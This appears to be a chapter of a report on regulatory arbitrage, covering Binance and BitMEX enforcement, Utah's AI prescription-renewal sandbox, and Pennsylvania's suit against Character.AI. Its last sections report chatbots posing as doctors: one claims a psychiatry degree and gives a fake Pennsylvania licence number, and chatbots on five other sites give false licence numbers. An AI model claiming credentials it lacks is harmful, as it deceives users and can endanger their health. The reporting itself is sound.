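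Regulators may be able to put pressure on offshore casinos through game studios. A British regulator has little power over an anonymous casino in Anjouan, but the casino would struggle to keep its customers without games they recognise. Most online casinos rent their slot machines and live card tables from a few large suppliers, which also need licences in Britain, New Jersey and other regulated markets. In December 2024 Britain's Gambling Commission opened a review of the licence of Evolution, the biggest provider of live casino games, after finding its games on unlicensed sites that British players could use. Evolution said it would cut off those sites.

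## Offshore cryptocurrency exchanges: BitMEX and Binance

BitMEX and Binance let customers around the world trade cryptocurrency or bet on its price. Both said they kept Americans out but earned a great deal from American customers. The founders of both companies pleaded guilty to US federal charges, and President Trump pardoned them in 2025.

### Companies based elsewhere, or nowhere

BitMEX sells derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of something else, such as bitcoin. A customer with $10,000 could take a position worth $1 million. BitMEX never registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), although companies that offer such contracts to the American public are required to register, verify their customers' identities, and guard against manipulation and money laundering.

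BitMEX's founders, Arthur Hayes, Ben Delo and Samuel Reed, set the company up in the Seychelles in 2014. It never had any employees there, and about half its staff worked in the United States, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020). Hayes told investors in 2015 that exchanges in the Seychelles needed no financial licence if they did all their business elsewhere.

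Binance, which started in 2017, went further and claimed to have no location. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian living in the United Arab Emirates, controlled dozens of companies in many countries. One in the Cayman Islands held trademarks and domain names, and two in Ireland owned many of the others. The CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), the court order that settled the regulator's case, describes this structure as a deliberate "maze" that hid who controlled the exchange and where it was.

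The American case for regulating Binance depended on its American customers, so Binance's claim to have no location did little to weaken the case. The claim could have made it harder to identify the right company to sue, but the order treated the Binance companies as one common enterprise. When the CFTC filed its case, its chairman said that "no location, or claimed lack of location" would stop the agency from protecting American investors (CFTC, 2023).

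### What the geoblocks checked

BitMEX checked only the user's internet address, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Most customers could open an account with an email address and no identity documents, so BitMEX could have been unable to tell apart a resident, a traveller and someone using a VPN. The CFTC alleged that at least 85,000 accounts with some American connection had deposited bitcoin worth more than $11 billion.

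Binance didn't restrict Americans for about two years. In June 2019 it changed its terms to say that it could not serve them, and in September it said it was blocking American internet addresses. But visitors from those addresses could still trade after confirming in a pop-up window that they were not American. Americans made up about 19.9% of its customers in January 2020 and 17.8% that June.

Binance announced in August 2021 that every user would have to prove their identity. Six months later it had verified only 30–40% of its customers. Users who had provided no identification could keep trading until May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

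Goldsmith answers critics of geoblocking by arguing that a border control can work without being perfect. This argument assumes that the company wants to keep people out. Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between 2017 and 2022. Its staff helped its most valuable American customers move to new accounts in the names of foreign companies, and it had a written policy on how staff should carry over those customers' privileges. More accurate location technology would not have solved this problem, because Binance already knew where these customers were.

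Identity checks are harder to evade than checks on internet addresses. The law firm Willkie (2021) read the BitMEX settlement as a warning that an overseas platform should not rely on internet addresses alone. But identity checks require honest users to hand over sensitive documents, and companies that use them lose customers. Zhao knew that some customers would leave if Binance introduced identity checks.

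### How the authorities proved what the companies knew

Both companies kept records of the customers they claimed to exclude. BitMEX had an internal dashboard of open accounts from restricted countries, and Delo and Reed regularly received emails about new American accounts. Hayes told another exchange in March 2016 that BitMEX blocked US residents, while thousands of them were trading there. The CFTC also alleged that Delo changed the recorded location to Canada for a prominent American user, who had brought in 1,336 other accounts.

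At Binance, Zhao received monthly revenue reports that showed the American share of customers. He told staff to replace "U.S." with "UNKWN" in some database fields, and to discuss American customers on apps that automatically deleted messages. Binance had also recorded meetings in which executives discussed American legal requirements. It delayed giving those recordings to prosecutors, so it received only part of the fine reduction it could have earned by cooperating.

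Deleting chats gave Binance limited protection because the company needed other records to run its business. An exchange has to know who its largest customers are to give them special treatment, and where its users are to report revenue by country. Relabelling its American users probably made things worse for Binance, since it is hard to explain innocently.

These findings differ in legal standing. The claims about BitMEX come from a complaint and were never tested at trial. Binance and Zhao admitted the facts in their criminal pleas, but they settled the CFTC's case without admitting most of its other findings, including the percentages of American customers.

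### Penalties and outside monitors

The CFTC and federal prosecutors acted against BitMEX on 1 October 2020. Its companies agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty in 2021, according to OffshoreAlert's *CFTC v. BitMEX et al*. The three founders pleaded guilty in 2022 to failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme. Each paid a $10 million criminal fine and received probation. Hayes's probation included six months of home detention.

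BitMEX had called itself the world's largest platform for cryptocurrency derivatives. By 2023 Binance was the largest cryptocurrency exchange of any kind, after breaking many of the same rules. As with PartyGaming and PokerStars, action against one company gave its competitors a chance to take its customers.

The settlements with Binance in November 2023 were much larger.

| Agency | Amount announced | Main conditions |
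|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $4.3 billion | Outside monitor for three years |
| FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau | $3.4 billion | Outside monitor for five years, complete exit from the US |
| CFTC | $2.7 billion | Independent directors, checks on the largest customers |
| OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office | $968 million | Cooperation with FinCEN's monitor |

The agencies credited many of the same payments, so Binance owed far less than the sum of these amounts. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2023) covers 1,667,153 apparent sanctions violations. Binance's system automatically matched buyers with sellers and, without proper controls, caused more than $898 million in trades between Americans and people in Iran.

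Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and resigned as chief executive. He agreed to pay a $50 million criminal fine, which could count towards the $150 million he owed the CFTC, and to stay out of Binance's management for three years after a monitor was appointed (Blockworks' *Here are the details of Binance and Changpeng Zhao’s plea deal*). Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, and the judge gave him four months. The CFTC also charged Samuel Lim, the former head of compliance, with aiding and abetting Binance's violations.

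An outside monitor is an independent firm that examines a company's systems and reports to the government, normally at the company's expense. Binance had already claimed for four years to exclude Americans, so another promise from its own compliance staff offered little assurance. The U.S. Treasury also kept access to the company's books, records and systems for five years. A monitor can check a geoblock much better than someone testing it from outside, because the monitor can compare the rule with the customer data. But monitors usually report in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the exchange still has American customers.

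### What made the companies reachable

BitMEX's offshore registration offered little protection because so much else was in the United States. Officers arrested Reed in Massachusetts. Hayes, an American citizen, lived in Hong Kong but owned property in the United States. He and Delo, who is British, both surrendered to American authorities in 2021. The company stored data with Amazon and had applied for an American trademark.

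BitMEX accepted only bitcoin, and Hayes told investors that avoiding ordinary money helped shield the exchange from regulation. He was partly right, since banks could not cut off customers' deposits to BitMEX as they had done to online casinos. But accepting only bitcoin did not protect the founders or their American staff.

Zhao was harder to reach because the United States has no extradition treaty with the Emirates, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. He could probably have stayed away, but only by giving up much of his freedom to travel and leaving Binance to face the charges without a deal. Binance also had a strong reason to settle. It relied on large trading firms in Chicago and New York to keep its markets active, and banks that deal in dollars would have been wary of an indicted company.

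Regulators in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Singapore and Britain also helped the CFTC. An offshore registration is much less useful if the offshore regulator answers requests for information.

Less powerful governments have tried to reach Binance through its employees. In February 2024 Nigeria detained Tigran Gambaryan, an American who led the company's work against financial crime, after he came to Abuja for talks. He spent eight months in custody on tax and money-laundering charges that Nigeria later dropped. Gambaryan did not run the company, and his job was to help stop the kind of crime Nigeria was complaining about. Charging an executive who made the decisions is easier to justify than detaining an employee because he happens to be in the country.

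### The pardons and the new investigation

On 27 March 2025 Trump pardoned BitMEX's three founders, a former employee and the company. BitMEX had pleaded guilty in 2024, and ten weeks before the pardon a judge had fined it another $100 million. The pardon apparently cancelled that fine. In April the Justice Department disbanded the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, whose deputy director had helped prosecute Binance. It also told prosecutors not to pursue exchanges for their users' acts or for unwitting regulatory breaches. In May the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its 2023 lawsuit against Binance and Zhao, and it cannot bring the same claims again.

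Trump pardoned Zhao that October. The White House called the prosecution part of the Biden administration's "war on cryptocurrency". Zhao's defenders could add that he had served his sentence and that prosecutors never charged him with fraud. Critics pointed out that an Abu Dhabi fund had invested $2 billion in Binance earlier in 2025 using a digital currency issued by the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

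A pardon covers crimes, so Zhao's did not cancel his civil settlement with the CFTC. It did not cover Binance either, and the company's guilty plea stood. But oversight of the company also depended on the administration. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was considering ending Binance's three-year monitorship early. The department had already ended monitorships early at other companies, including the commodity trader Glencore.

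A year later the department was again investigating Binance, this time over whether it had broken sanctions by failing to stop certain trades, McKay (2026) reported in *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions*. The head of the department's criminal division confirmed in October 2026 that it was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). Prosecutors in Manhattan had applied to seize $61 million that they linked to black-market sales of Iranian oil. They have not charged Binance or its staff, and the company says it has zero tolerance for sanctions violations.

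Other reports from 2026 raise doubts about how much Binance has changed. A change in how it cooperates with police has frustrated them, according to PYMNTS's *Binance Law Enforcement Cooperation Policy Frustrates Police* (2026). Binance knew of some suspicious transactions by an executive before it dismissed him and referred its findings to the Justice Department, according to International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026). Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance* reports that Senate Democrats asked the Treasury and Justice Departments for updates on their oversight of the company.

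The new investigation doesn't show that enforcement has returned to what it was in 2023, because an administration can care a great deal about money reaching Iran without caring much whether an exchange registers with the CFTC. Offshore companies therefore have to guess which American rules the government will enforce in a few years, and some will bet on a change of government. A founder considering the same strategy today would see that Binance received a very large fine, but also that its founder spent four months in prison and was later pardoned.

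Other governments could not easily have replaced the American case. Canada, where Zhao is a citizen, fined Binance about C$6 million in 2024, roughly a thousandth of the American total. Penalties already paid and evidence already in public court records are the hardest results for a later administration to undo.

### One licence for the whole European Union

The EU has taken a different approach with its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), whose rules for exchanges took effect on 30 December 2024. An exchange authorised in one member state may serve customers in all 27. Existing companies could operate under the old national rules until July 2026, though some countries set earlier deadlines.

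MiCA addresses exchanges' claims to have no location. It requires an exchange to have a registered office in a member state where it does at least some of its business. The exchange's effective management must be in the EU, and at least one director must live there. An empty office in the Seychelles would not meet these requirements, nor would a network of companies run from Dubai.

But the company chooses the member state, so it can look for the most lenient regulator. Malta attracted early suspicion because it authorised several large exchanges within weeks of the start. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, reviewed one Maltese authorisation in 2025. It found that Malta's regulator had enough staff and expertise but had approved the company before resolving some important issues. One case cannot show that Malta is lax in general.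 Malta had also licensed cryptocurrency companies under its own law since 2018, which may explain some of its speed.

A weak check has more serious consequences here than in gambling, because Austria can ignore a Maltese casino licence but must normally accept a Maltese authorisation under MiCA. Like a state in the nurses' compact, Austria depends on how carefully another government vets applicants. If Austria suspects that an exchange is breaking the rules, it must first tell the home regulator and ESMA, and can take its own measures only if the problem continues.

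In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators said that national authorities were applying MiCA very differently, and asked that ESMA supervise the largest companies directly. France's regulator warned that it might try to block companies licensed elsewhere in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving supervision of these companies to ESMA. Malta argued that central supervision would add bureaucracy and make Europe less competitive. The change would stop companies from seeking out a lenient national authority, but it would also make every customer in the EU depend on one regulator's judgement.

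Exchanges could still serve Europeans without any authorisation, because MiCA lets a foreign company accept customers who approach it entirely on their own initiative. An exchange that wants European business has a reason to say that all of its customers did. To disprove this, regulators would need the same kind of evidence that exposed BitMEX and Binance, such as internal messages, marketing payments and reports on where the revenue came from.

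## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with human doctors. Doctronic is a New York company, according to Medical Economics (2026). Unlike Binance, which took American customers without registering with American regulators, Doctronic first asked its patients' own state for permission, and Utah agreed to suspend the rules that blocked the system.

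### What Utah suspended

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a regulatory sandbox to run. The office cannot suspend a rule unless the head of the agency that enforces it also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, and the office can end it at any time. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

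The state and the company signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, more than two months before they announced it. In it, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, when the AI renews a prescription in the agreed way
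- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to give patients their medical records
- the rules on unprofessional conduct, for Doctronic clinicians whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber

The last promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public statements. Its FAQ describes the licensing standards for the responsible professionals as "untouched", yet the division has agreed not to apply them to a doctor whose name is merely attached to the AI's renewals. The Done case showed that a licensed clinician's name on a prescription can guarantee very little.

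All other laws still apply, including federal and privacy laws, and patients can still sue. The signed agreement has no insurance clause, but the office now says every company must carry insurance for harm caused by its AI or set aside its own money for claims. Doctronic must also report monthly how many renewals the AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or injuries it learns of.

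In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-authored the study, and urgent care differs from renewing long-term medicines.

### One renewal from request to pharmacy

Suppose a man in Moab has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and cannot see his doctor for six weeks.

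1. He confirms that he is physically in Utah, a step that Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes, and proves his identity through an outside checking service. Doctronic must tell him that he is dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state.
2. He photographs the label on his old pill bottle. The software matches the name to his identity and reads the drug and dose.
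3. Doctronic looks him up in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over.
4. The AI asks about his condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests.
5. If his answers fit the guidelines, the AI approves another 30, 60 or 90 days at the same dose. If they don't, it passes him to a doctor.
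6. The prescription goes to his pharmacy under a human doctor's name, with a note that an AI produced it. The pharmacist can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The patient can ask for a human at any stage and has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. It works from a list of about 190 medicines, which includes antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers but excludes controlled drugs and injections.

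The agreement sets three phases of review by doctors. Originally, a doctor had to review each of the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before anything reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision afterwards, and then they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The office has since tightened the first phase. Each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

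This is a real improvement, but 250 prescriptions is still a small sample. If doctors found no dangerous errors in it, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at a 95% confidence level. Renewals of common drugs could also move a group into the next phase before doctors had seen many cases involving its rarer drugs.

### What the AI cannot see

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not why a doctor prescribed them or what has happened since. Doctronic would not learn of a recent diagnosis of kidney disease, for example, unless the patient mentioned it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record.

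The office admitted that such a record helps most in treating long-term illness, which is the kind of care Doctronic provides. But it argued that ordinary care often doesn't meet the same standard. Busy clinics approve renewals in batches with little review, and in most states a pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber may supply an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many of them might have no record for Doctronic to fetch.

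The office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and record why any decline to do so. That seems reasonable for a man who needs another month of lisinopril, but it is harder to defend for some other drugs on the list. The office said the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memo gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests matter.

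The memo also proposed new conditions for riskier drugs. For instance, patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor at around 90 days.

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office also wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for the pilot, and it now says participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The agreement had preserved patients' right to sue from the beginning, but a patient who read the terms could easily have thought they had no such right.

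### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of requests. News reports give two figures for how often doctors agreed with those recommendations, 91% and 97%, and both are correct.

The first doctor to review the recommendation agreed with it in 91% of those cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then looked at the case. The 97% is the share of cases in which either doctor thought the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Out of every 100 requests, the results are roughly as follows.

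| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this appropriate | 19 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought this too cautious | 9 |

The 91% figure is the better measure because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the AI's score but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked the other 91% of cases, they would presumably have objected to some of them.

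Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the requests, and the company wants to reach the phases that need less of their time. The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. Neither outlet gives the number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Agreement between a doctor and an AI also doesn't show what happened to the patients.

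Utah officials drew a more favourable conclusion. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, they reported that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. They also said an independent evaluation had begun, which should provide better evidence than any of the figures so far.

Three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to hurt ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The case for the pilot is that easier renewals will stop people from running out of medicine, and it will take longer to find out whether easier renewals have that effect.

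### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because someone has to check whether the drug still works and is still safe, and that patients who skip this check can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

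The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the pilot was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that it had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

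The answer about doctors' reviews was a fair reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it did not address the later phases, when prescriptions would go out before any doctor had seen them. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, concentrated on those phases in a letter of 25 June. It urged the board to oppose the change until independent evidence showed that it was safe. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which could affect the reviewing doctors as well. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) had told the office in May that renewals were too complex to treat as low-risk.

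The board did not get the suspension it sought, but the office made some changes. Clinical experts had reviewed Doctronic's drug list before the launch and kept flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also disturb the heart's rhythm. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the choice of drugs, the office removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. Flecainide might never have been on the list if the office had consulted the medical board in 2025. The board now has a working group that reviews new proposals.

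### Federal approval

States regulate doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under Utah's authority. Some experts think it directly affects medical decisions and therefore needs the FDA's attention, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

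The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This matters because federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, and Utah cannot waive federal law. Having a human doctor's name on each prescription may help Doctronic, since the company can say a licensed person issued it. But the FDA has not ruled that the service is lawful, and a later administration could take a different view, just as the Justice Department has changed its approach to cryptocurrency exchanges more than once.

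This is close to categorical arbitrage, which relies on differences between legal labels. Doctronic calls its software a kind of practitioner, and the state, which regulates practitioners, has suspended the relevant rules. The federal agency that might classify the software as a device has not intervened. Much of the day-to-day control over the AI therefore comes from a single contract, which the office can change without a legislative vote.

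### From renewals to diagnosis

By October 2026 the sandbox covered several more companies.

| Company | What its AI may do | Checks at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | A doctor reviews the first 250 requests and must agree with more than 98% |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | A doctor reviews every renewal |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels | Two doctors approve every prescription |

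The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to hand over any patient who shows signs of mania or suicidal thoughts, or who is pregnant. The required agreement rises to 99% in the next phase. Doctronic's agreement promised benchmarks but gave no numbers. On either measure, Doctronic's early results would have fallen short of Legion's first threshold, although the two companies may count disagreements differently.

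Nolla's pilot goes much further than the others, because no human doctor has seen the patient or chosen the treatment beforehand. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. The company can apply to have prescriptions reviewed afterwards instead once, over hundreds of cases, doctors have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and the AI has missed no case that it should have blocked. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes the pilot as prescribing without direct human oversight, which is not true of the first stage but may become true later.

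A fifth company, Expect Fitness, may assess patients and give them physiotherapy exercises. On 5 October, the state announced outside evaluators and new pilots for renewals, acne and physiotherapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on by 9 October (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

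Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. Its one-year term ended in October 2026, and the office said it would have to decide whether to continue the pilot.

### Patients and pharmacies outside Utah

Utah's waiver is one state agency's promise about its own enforcement, so it doesn't bind boards or pharmacies outside Utah. It covers only renewals for Utah residents that are sent to pharmacists with a Utah licence.

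If the man from Moab takes his renewal to a pharmacy in Colorado, the pharmacist will see a human doctor's name and perhaps a note that an AI produced the prescription. The pharmacist would then have to decide whether the prescription was valid under Colorado law. The man could avoid this problem by collecting 90 days of tablets in Moab and taking them with him.

If he runs out while he is in Colorado, the location check should stop him from using the service, though it could fail as BitMEX's did if it relies on internet addresses. If he gets past it, the usual rule places the care in Colorado, which could treat it as unlicensed practice whatever Utah has promised. Driving across the state line works for some video visits with human doctors, but it would not help a Colorado resident here because the agreement covers only Utah residents.

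The doctors named on the renewals may be licensed in several states. Another state's board could still discipline them for treating its residents, but it would have little reason to act while all the patients are in Utah.

### Whether other states follow

Arizona and Texas had created AI sandboxes by January 2026 and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Delaware has one too, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, which expects other states to have disputes like the one with Utah's medical board. A state with a sandbox has not necessarily approved an AI prescriber.

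ABC News reported that lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have gone further and introduced bills to license AI medical services. Utah is considering a similar approach for the long term. One idea in its slides is to treat AI like a doctor, with FDA-evaluated training and a state-supervised "digital residency." Other states, by contrast, have barred AI from providing therapy.

Two bills in Congress would help companies like Doctronic, but neither would by itself let AI prescribe in every state. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy. A company with a waiver would still have to comply with each state's licensing law. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber under federal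 drug law, but only if the FDA had authorised the system and the state had approved it.

### A contained trial or the start of a race

Several facts support the view that Utah's pilots are a contained trial. The patients are Utah residents, so state officials have to answer to the people they put at risk, whereas Curaçao and the Seychelles hosted companies whose customers were mostly elsewhere. Utah also publishes its agreements, and most of its changes to Doctronic's have made the terms stricter.

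States could compete to offer the most lenient rules even if no patient crosses a border. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", and they have since talked to regulators in Arizona. A company that Utah turns down can try another state, and a state that wants the industry has a reason to require less of companies. Utah officials deny any interest in companies' profits, though the state's Department of Commerce said when it opened its AI office that it aimed to encourage Utah's young AI industry.

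The speed of the expansion is some evidence for a race. Utah's trials went from renewing existing prescriptions to diagnosing acne in nine months, and the state had about 40 further proposals to evaluate. In March 2026 the office's director, Zachary Boyd, gave pink eye and urinary infections as examples of routine problems that AI might handle, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). An AI that treated a urinary infection would do the same work as the app in the earlier Alaska example, but with the permission of the patient's state.

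Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law who sits on Utah's advisory group, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), her commentary on the pilot, nevertheless calls its safeguards meaningful. Utah signs a separate agreement for each use, which reduces the risk of scope creep if the office treats each agreement as a new decision.

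So far the evidence fits a contained trial better than a race, mainly because Utah has kept the service within the state and doctors were still checking every Doctronic renewal months after the launch. It would look more like a race if Utah let companies into the later phases before the independent evaluation was finished, or if another state accepted Utah's approval in place of its own review. Accepting Utah's approval could do more damage, because the only detailed results so far come from Doctronic's own doctors, and a state that relied on those results would be repeating Utah's experiment with less supervision.

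## Chatbots that give medical or legal advice without a licence

An investigator for Pennsylvania's licensing agency opened a free account on Character.AI, a site where users invent chatbot characters and talk to them. He searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, whose description began "Doctor of psychiatry". When he wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him for medication, and it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

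The chatbot also said that Emilie had a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a British registration. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said she was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid number for a doctor in the state. On 1 May 2026 the State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the site, in Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the conversation.

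Character Technologies presents its product as entertainment, which is closer to categorical arbitrage than to jurisdictional arbitrage. It is a Delaware corporation with its main office in California, but it doesn't seem to have chosen either state to escape medical licensing.

### What Pennsylvania has to prove

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids unlicensed people to practise medicine, purport to practise it, use a title such as "physician", or otherwise present themselves as authorised to practise. The board therefore doesn't have to show that Emilie diagnosed anybody. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks this makes the case fairly easy to prove, since a false claim to hold a licence may be enough.

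Under the Act, the board also does not have to show that anyone was injured. Licensing is supposed to stop unqualified people before they hurt a patient, so a board that had to wait for a victim would usually act too late. A court that finds unlawful practice "shall enjoin" it, which leaves the judge little room to excuse it as harmless. The board can therefore base its whole case on one staged conversation, although users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

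This advantage may not survive a constitutional challenge. Washington, D.C. lost to the counsellor Elizabeth Brokamp because it lacked evidence of harm, and a state statute cannot waive that kind of constitutional requirement. But Character Technologies would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot's output is speech, which the judge in *Garcia* declined to hold.

The suit did not need an AI law. A lawyer TechTarget interviewed expects other states to bring similar suits under licensing laws that are decades old.

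### The company's defence

Character Technologies replies that its users create the characters, that the characters are fictional, and that each chat includes notices to treat everything as fiction. Other notices warn users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

This is a reasonable answer for a character in a hospital drama. It is weaker for Emilie, because the investigator asked a factual question about a real licence in a real state and got a false answer. Cooley warns that a disclaimer can even hurt a company by showing that it knew the law. The state's case has a difficulty too, because the Act was written for a person who poses as a doctor, and Character Technologies never claimed to be a doctor. The complaint has to treat the company as responsible for "allowing" a character to pose as one.

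The lawyer in TechTarget's report also expects the company to cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A user presumably wrote Emilie's description, so Section 230 might cover it. But the company's own model produced the licence number, which seems unlikely to count as a user's post.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of the platform

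Pennsylvania's suit was apparently still undecided when Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The suit can explain only a small part of the bankruptcy, since it asks for no money. The company also faced lawsuits over harm to children.

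Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts a government enforcing its regulatory powers, as long as it is not trying to collect money. Pennsylvania can therefore probably continue its suit against Character Technologies. CBS News reported that the company has put the business up for sale and plans to keep operating in the meantime. A sale would be a harder problem for Pennsylvania than the bankruptcy, because an order against Character Technologies would achieve little if another company ran the site. The state would have to add the buyer to the case or persuade the court that the order binds the buyer too.

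Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court what conditions they wanted any buyer to meet, including the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states had negotiated with the company over safety terms before it filed but had not reached an agreement. They also worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

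The notice did not bind anyone, but it reserved the states' right to object to the sale. This gives the states some influence they would lack in an ordinary dispute, because a buyer who wants a quick, uncontested purchase has a reason to accept their conditions. Removing those characters would still be a large job, because the buyer would have to find them among the more than 18 million that users have created.

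### Five more sites with false licence numbers

A month after Pennsylvania sued, the news organisation Spotlight PA tried the investigator's method on other companies. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter found ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots by searching articles and message boards. The reporter chose a ready-made doctor or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed symptoms, asked for a diagnosis and asked about credentials.

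Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on Talkie with more than 37,000 "connectors", suggested that the symptoms described to it could come from depression and gave its licence number as 12345. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

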